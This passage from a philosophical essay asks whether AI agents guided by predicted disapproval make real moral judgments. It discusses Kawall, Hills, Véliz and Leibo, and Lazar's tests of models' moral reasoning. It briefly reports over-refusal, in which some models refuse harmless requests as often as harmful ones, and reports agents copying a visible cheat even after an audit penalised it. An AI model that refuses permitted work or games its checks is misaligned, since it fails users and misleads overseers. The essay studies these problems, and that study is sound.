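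Ideal observer theories hold that an action is right because an ideal observer would approve of it, as Kawall (2006) makes clear in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*. This view suits an evaluator well, because a perfect prediction of the observer's approval would also be a perfect prediction of rightness. But it faces an old puzzle from Plato, since it implies that letting children starve would be right if the observer approved of it. A defender can answer that nobody who vividly imagined the children's hunger could approve. That is plausible, but it suggests that the hunger makes the act wrong and the observer merely notices. A prediction of the observer's reaction would then be only evidence of wrongness, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever, and the designer would need some independent reason to trust that evidence.

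The designer also needs training data, and nobody has recorded an ideal observer's reactions. Kawall answers an older form of this worry from the philosophers Linda Zagzebski and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, who doubt that limited human beings could anticipate what an omniscient observer would feel. He replies that we can predict how a bat will react without having echolocation. He thinks that in most ordinary cases, people of good character who know the relevant facts will react as the observer would. They can use ordinary methods to do so, such as talking to others who may notice their biases. They will sometimes be wrong, but few philosophers now think that knowledge requires certainty.

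I̶n machine learning the comparison with bats breaks down, because people who predict bats have watched bats.

 

Nobody can check a prediction of the ideal observer's judgment against an actual judgment, because the observer is hypothetical. It is also unclear who in the village has good character, since the people who shun the family think of themselves as decent.

A designer could still record how people's judgments change as they come closer to the ideal. Suppose 80% of the villagers condemn feeding the family, compared with 50% of those who learn that the original accusation was false and 20% of those who have also spent an afternoon with the children. An evaluator could learn from many such changes to estimate how people would judge if they reached the ideal. But an afternoon with the village's best orator would also change people's minds, perhaps in the other direction, and the designer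 would have to decide which changes count as improvements. Sayre-McCord's point about coordination also still applies, because two designers who extrapolated honestly could reach different answers, and their agents would then lose the common standard that makes a community's actual norms useful.

So the objection holds against every evaluator that learns what actual people condemn. Wrongness could instead be defined as what an idealised judge would condemn, but an evaluator would have no data on that judge's verdicts to learn from. Predicted disapproval is still evidence of wrongness, and it is better evidence when the people who disapprove know the facts and have nothing to gain.

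### Doing right for the wrong reason

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) discuss weapons that choose their own targets. They imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a particular ethnic group. When that group's army invades his country, he enlists and kills only soldiers whom the rules of war allow him to kill. Something still seems wrong with what he does. They argue that an autonomous weapon would also be morally deficient because it could not make decisions for the right reasons, even if its decisions were as good as a human soldier's or better.

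The same argument applies to the late invoice:

1. An action expresses a moral judgment only if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right.
2. Paying on time is right because the retailer agreed to it and the supplier needs the money.
3. The purchasing agent pays on time because its evaluator predicts disapproval.
4. So its payment doesn't express a moral judgment.

In *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, Podschwadek (2017) argues that a praiseworthy machine must follow moral rules because it values them, not because it fears punishment or has been hardwired to behave. This requirement counts against the disapproval rule as well as the penalty rule. To meet it, a machine must be able to reflect on its own beliefs and desires and decide whether they are good reasons to act. Podschwadek notes that such a machine could also decide that the rules are incoherent or incomplete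 and stop following them. A retailer that mainly wants its invoices paid may therefore prefer a machine without this ability, even though it wouldn't be praiseworthy.

Even valuing morality may not be enough. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that good people care directly about things like their friends, honesty and fair treatment. He thought that someone whose basic concern was to do what is right, and who looked after their children only for that reason, would be making a fetish of morality. An agent guided by a perfect model of Firth's observer would be like this person, since it would care about the supplier's unpaid wages only because they affect the observer's verdict.

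But people often seek a verdict *because* they care about someone. If I ask a friend whether a joke would hurt a colleague, I probably ask because I don't want to hurt the colleague and don't trust my own sense of humour. Concern for doing right is also useful when other feelings run out. A nurse at the end of a double shift may have no sympathy left for a rude patient and treat him well out of duty, and few people would call that a fetish. Smith's charge is convincing against an agent that has no other moral concern, and a designer can add one:

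U(a) − v × H(a) − w × P(classified as wrong)

H(a) is the harm the action does to the people it affects, and v is the weight on that harm. Suppose late payment is still worth 10 to the retailer, w is 20, and the weighted harm to the supplier is 12. Opinion in the trade then shifts, and the probability that people would call late payment wrong falls from 0.9 to 0.1, although the supplier needs the money just as much as before. An agent that counts only disapproval scores late payment at 10 − 2 = 8 and starts paying late, while one that also counts harm scores it at 10 − 12 − 2 = −4 and continues to pay on Friday.

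An experimenter could run this comparison on a real agent by changing what it believes about people's opinions while keeping the supplier's need fixed, much as Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about their grader. The result would show whether the agent responds to the opinions or to the need. This matters even to a designer who doesn't care about praise, because the two agents behave differently when people approve of a harmful act or disapprove of a harmless one.

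The objection is therefore a good reason to give an agent other moral motives besides predicted disapproval, but it gives little reason to leave out the evaluator. Purves and colleagues would probably answer that a machine can't have reasons at all, so a term for harm is no more a reason than a term for disapproval. Whether they are right depends on what a machine can understand or feel.

### A verdict without understanding

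In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises a moral question. Instead of thinking it through, Eleanor asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. If the friend is reliable, Eleanor may now know this, but she doesn't understand why it is wrong. Hills treats understanding as a group of abilities. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, draw the conclusion for themselves from the reasons, and do the same in a similar case with slightly different reasons.

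An evaluator trained on other people's labels seems to be in Eleanor's position:

1. Full moral judgment requires some grasp of why an action is wrong.
2. An evaluator that learns from labels or sanctions acquires verdicts without the reasons for them.
3. So it doesn't make full moral judgments.

An agent that predicts disapproval without knowing what people value is most likely to go wrong in new cases. *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem* (Badea and Artus, 2021) takes from Wittgenstein the claim that no rule contains the criteria for its own application. Its example is the "flying wedge" in early American football, in which players linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field together. No rule prohibited the wedge, but the sport banned it because it was dangerous and because it replaced skill with brute strength, although the rules never mentioned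 skill. An agent that had memorised every past ruling, but didn't know what people valued in the game, would have had little reason to expect the ban.

Normative competence in Hadfield's sense is the skill of foreseeing and avoiding sanctions, which doesn't require understanding why an act is wrong. Lazar's 2026 essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* uses the same phrase for the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. Suppose an agent predicts perfectly how the trade will react to late payment but has no idea what is bad about paying late. It is competent only in Hadfield's sense. An agent that pays a supplier on time because the supplier's employees may otherwise go unpaid, but has no idea how the trade would react to late payment, is competent only in Lazar's sense.

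Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, also separates analytical competence, which is knowing what the reasons support, from practical competence, which is tending to act on those reasons. A person can have either without the other. His group has mostly tested analytical competence.

### How well current models handle reasons

In the group's first test, in 2025, judges compared moral analyses of 12 short cases without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. They rated the models' analyses at least as highly as the human ones, although the models did less well relative to humans when the researchers added irrelevant detail. In a later test, models listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, and their lists changed little when the researchers added distractions such as irrelevant detail or a surrounding chat. A weak model with half a billion parameters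 failed completely on the noisy cases, so the test can detect failure, but Lazar accepts that it may not be hard enough to find the remaining weaknesses of strong models.

Lazar also disputes a result less favorable to the models. For a benchmark called MoReBench, philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria for 1,000 moral cases, and the best models scored about 60% to 70%. Nobody knew what a person would have scored, so Lazar and his colleague Menghang Zhu had models write the criteria, as the philosophers had done. The models scored as high as 89% under the benchmark's scoring method. Their original scores also improved significantly when the researchers removed ambiguities from the philosophers' criteria.

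Models did worse when they had to decide whether a rule deserved obedience. The researchers wrote requests for help in getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, where helping would harm nobody, and mixed in requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate. Grok also failed to distinguish between them, but it erred toward helping, including with many of the harmful requests. Claude and Gemini told the two kinds apart noticeably better. Lazar attributes the failures to how companies train their models, not to a lack of ability.

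Another test measured whether a model's values were consistent. The researchers wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each describing something better than the one before. A ladder might run from saving one life to saving a thousand. The models agreed with the intended order about 97% of the time. The researchers then had them choose between each statement in a ladder and an unrelated one, 20 times for each pair. If a model prefers saving a thousand lives to saving ten, it should choose the thousand over the unrelated statement at least as often as it chooses the ten. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, while a base model, not yet trained to be an assistant, scored 10%.

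These results suggest that strong models have several of the abilities on Hills's list, including picking out the reasons in a case and explaining them. They are weaker at applying the same reasons consistently across cases, which is the ability that best distinguishes understanding from a large stock of good answers. Lazar remarks that current models find it easy to justify any side of a question. Semler's (2025) Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, concludes that existing AI systems lack both moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons. The thesis dates from January 2025, before any of Lazar's tests, so it can't establish whether current models lack them too.

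Good reasoning also doesn't guarantee a good conclusion. Lazar doesn't assume that moral dilemmas have objectively right answers, and counts a response as reasonable if it is well argued and falls within a socially acceptable range. In the village, a thoughtful defence of shunning the family could meet that standard.

The argument from understanding is sound against an evaluator such as the Classifier Norm Model, which gives one number for one frame of a game. It is much weaker against an evaluator built from a language model that can explain its verdict, though it remains open whether the verdict depends on the stated reason. A designer can test this by changing the fact that the explanation relies on. If the evaluator says late payment is wrong because the supplier has wages to pay, the designer can add that the supplier has enough money in the bank to cover a year's wages. The verdict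 should then become less severe if it depended on that reason.

### Judgment without feeling

In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Carissa Véliz, in *Moral Zombies* (2021), argues that algorithms are moral zombies. Her argument is roughly this:

1. To understand what it means to hurt someone, one must know from experience what pain is.
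2. A being that feels nothing can't value anything, and a being that values nothing can't act for moral reasons.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. So they neither understand moral wrongs nor act for moral reasons.

Véliz writes that, for such a system, values are at most items on a list with numbers for their importance. That is a fair description of w and v in the formulas above.

Malle and Scheutz, in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, note that people can make moral judgments without much emotion, and find no compelling evidence that emotion is necessary for them. They also doubt that a robot needs empathy. If a robot reduced other people's pain by paying careful attention to their situation and emotional states, they think few people would insist that it wasn't acting morally. But they expect trouble if the robot sounds cold, because people want outrage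 or concern from someone who reports that a man hit a child in the face, and a flat statement about how much blame he deserves could upset them.

This reply doesn't fully meet Véliz's argument. A person who judges a case calmly has felt pain at other times and knows what it is like. Experiments with human participants can't show what a being that had *never* felt anything would understand. People born unable to feel physical pain come closer to such a being, and they can learn that it is wrong to hurt others. But they know fear and grief, so their case shows only that someone can understand a harm without having felt that kind of harm.

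Lazar suggests that AI systems could provide evidence for or against sentimentalism, the view that moral judgment rests on emotion. A system without feelings that judged moral questions well might be a counterexample. If its judgments turned out to depend on internal circuits that work like emotions, sentimentalism might gain support instead. Semler argues in a thesis that moral agency doesn't require consciousness, but that a lack of consciousness would still keep a machine out of certain roles in the moral community.

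Behdadi and Munthe think the debate over whether moral agency requires consciousness has become stuck (*A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, 2020). Those who require consciousness say that an agent needs it to assess a situation morally, and that blame is pointless unless its target can feel something like shame or remorse. Their opponents answer that nobody can observe another person's experiences, so we already rely on behaviour when we treat each other as moral agents. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders drop the requirement. For them, a moral agent has to interact with its surroundings, be able to change without immediate outside influence, and adapt how it changes in response to what happens. A spam filter that learns from its mistakes arguably meets all three conditions, which suggests they are too weak.

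Behdadi and Munthe propose asking instead how far people should include machines in practices such as holding someone responsible. For the purchasing agent, this replaces one unanswerable question with several easier ones, such as whether the supplier should complain to the agent about a late payment or claim compensation from it. These two can be answered without knowing whether the agent feels anything. Malle and Scheutz observe that blame gives a wrongdoer reasons not to repeat the wrong, so complaining to the agent makes sense if it can learn from the complaint. The supplier should claim compensation from the retailer, which chose to use the agent and kept the money.

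Malle and Scheutz similarly separate moral competence from moral agency. Competence has five parts: a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral judgment, moral decision-making, and communication, such as justifying an action or apologising for it. A machine can have some parts without others. An internal moral evaluator contributes mainly to judgment, and the disapproval rule adds a simple form of decision-making. Neither enables the agent to explain itself to the supplier.

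Véliz's argument, which remains unrefuted, bears on whether the agent deserves credit or blame and on which decisions people should hand over. It gives no reason to expect that an evaluator will predict badly or that the agent will behave badly. Semler thinks that delegating moral decisions to AI is wrong even when the results are reliable, because what should have been a moral action becomes mere behaviour. This loss seems slight for a routine invoice but much greater for a decision about whether to kill someone, the case that worried Purves and colleagues.

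### If people also complete patterns

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, reject much of the contrast that all these arguments draw between a machine that predicts and a person who judges. They propose that people also act by prediction, as if each brain contained something like a language model trained on the surrounding culture. On their account, someone deciding what to do works out what kind of situation they are in and what kind of person they are, then completes the pattern by answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation ..."

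In one example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She is hungry and likes apples, so the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. A memory that apples are forbidden would have a stronger effect and come up in many more situations.

This account of norms starts from conventions, which are patterns of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. Editing the precedents in a person's memory would change their behaviour to match. An action is normative when strangers, by convention, approve of it or disapprove of the alternative. In this theory, a sanction is information about what people do and accept, rather than a penalty they subtract from a gain, and it affects everyone who hears of it. If I tell a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister suffers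 nothing, but my friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave.

A purchasing agent of this kind would work out what a decent buyer does with an invoice due on Friday, and pay it, without using the penalty rule or the disapproval rule. But if its instructions began with the goal of maximising quarterly profits, it would complete a different pattern and might well pay late. Leibo and colleagues regard listing the options and choosing the one with the best expected consequences as itself a norm, which economists and engineers teach and enforce.

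The theory fits some language-model behaviour that neither decision rule explains. Vaid's agents, for example, often copied a visible cheat even after an audit had penalised it, as one would expect if the cheat worked as a precedent. This fit is not very surprising, because researchers build language models to complete patterns, so the claim about people needs separate evidence.

Some of that evidence comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's work on "moral dumbfounding". Participants condemned acts such as eating one's own dead pet dog, and kept their verdict even after the interviewer had rebutted every reason they could give. Leibo and colleagues take this to show that people often act on norms they can't put into words and supply reasons afterwards. They also cite Hadza bow makers in Tanzania, who make effective hunting bows without knowing some of the design trade-offs and often explained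 their choices by saying that this was the Hadza way.

Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory is simpler than rational-choice theories, which need both a drive to maximise something and a list of what each person wants. This is hard to accept as it stands, because a trained language model contains a vast amount of learned detail, and a theory that can draw on all of it could explain almost any behaviour after the fact.

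If the theory is right, it weakens the objections about reasons and understanding. An evaluator that can't say why late payment is wrong would be no worse off than Haidt's participants. But a standard can be right even if people often fall short of it. Haidt also designed his cases to exclude the usual reasons, such as harm to someone. People can easily say what is wrong with the late payment, and many would change their minds if they learned that the supplier had asked for the delay. The theory can accommodate this, since the supplier's request would become part of the pattern, just as Bob's did. In that sense, completing a pattern can be a way of responding to a reason, for a person or a machine.

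The theory deals less with feeling. In the 2024 version, an emotional state can be one of the things that influence what a person does next, but Leibo and colleagues don't discuss whether anyone has to experience it.

Leibo and colleagues set aside the question of how disapproval differs from wrongness. They say that what is appropriate doesn't always match what is morally good, and mention slavery as an order that people once considered appropriate. They want to replace the search for shared values with the question of how people who disagree can live together. In the 2024 paper, they treat moral language as a form of sanction. Someone who calls something moral is asserting that the community approves of it and disapproves of the opposite, which makes listeners more likely to do it.

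That account describes much everyday moral talk well, but it doesn't fit the villager who says that shunning the family is wrong. She knows that her neighbours approve of it, so she can't be reporting their disapproval. Leibo and colleagues could say that she is trying to start a new pattern of sanctions, and she may be. But she also thinks that the village was wrong before she spoke, and would have been wrong even if nobody had ever objected. An evaluator trained on the village could predict how her neighbours will treat her, but not whether she is right. Leibo and colleagues allow that there may be moral truths that every lasting society has to recognise, such as a requirement to minimise harm, but they take no position on whether there are.
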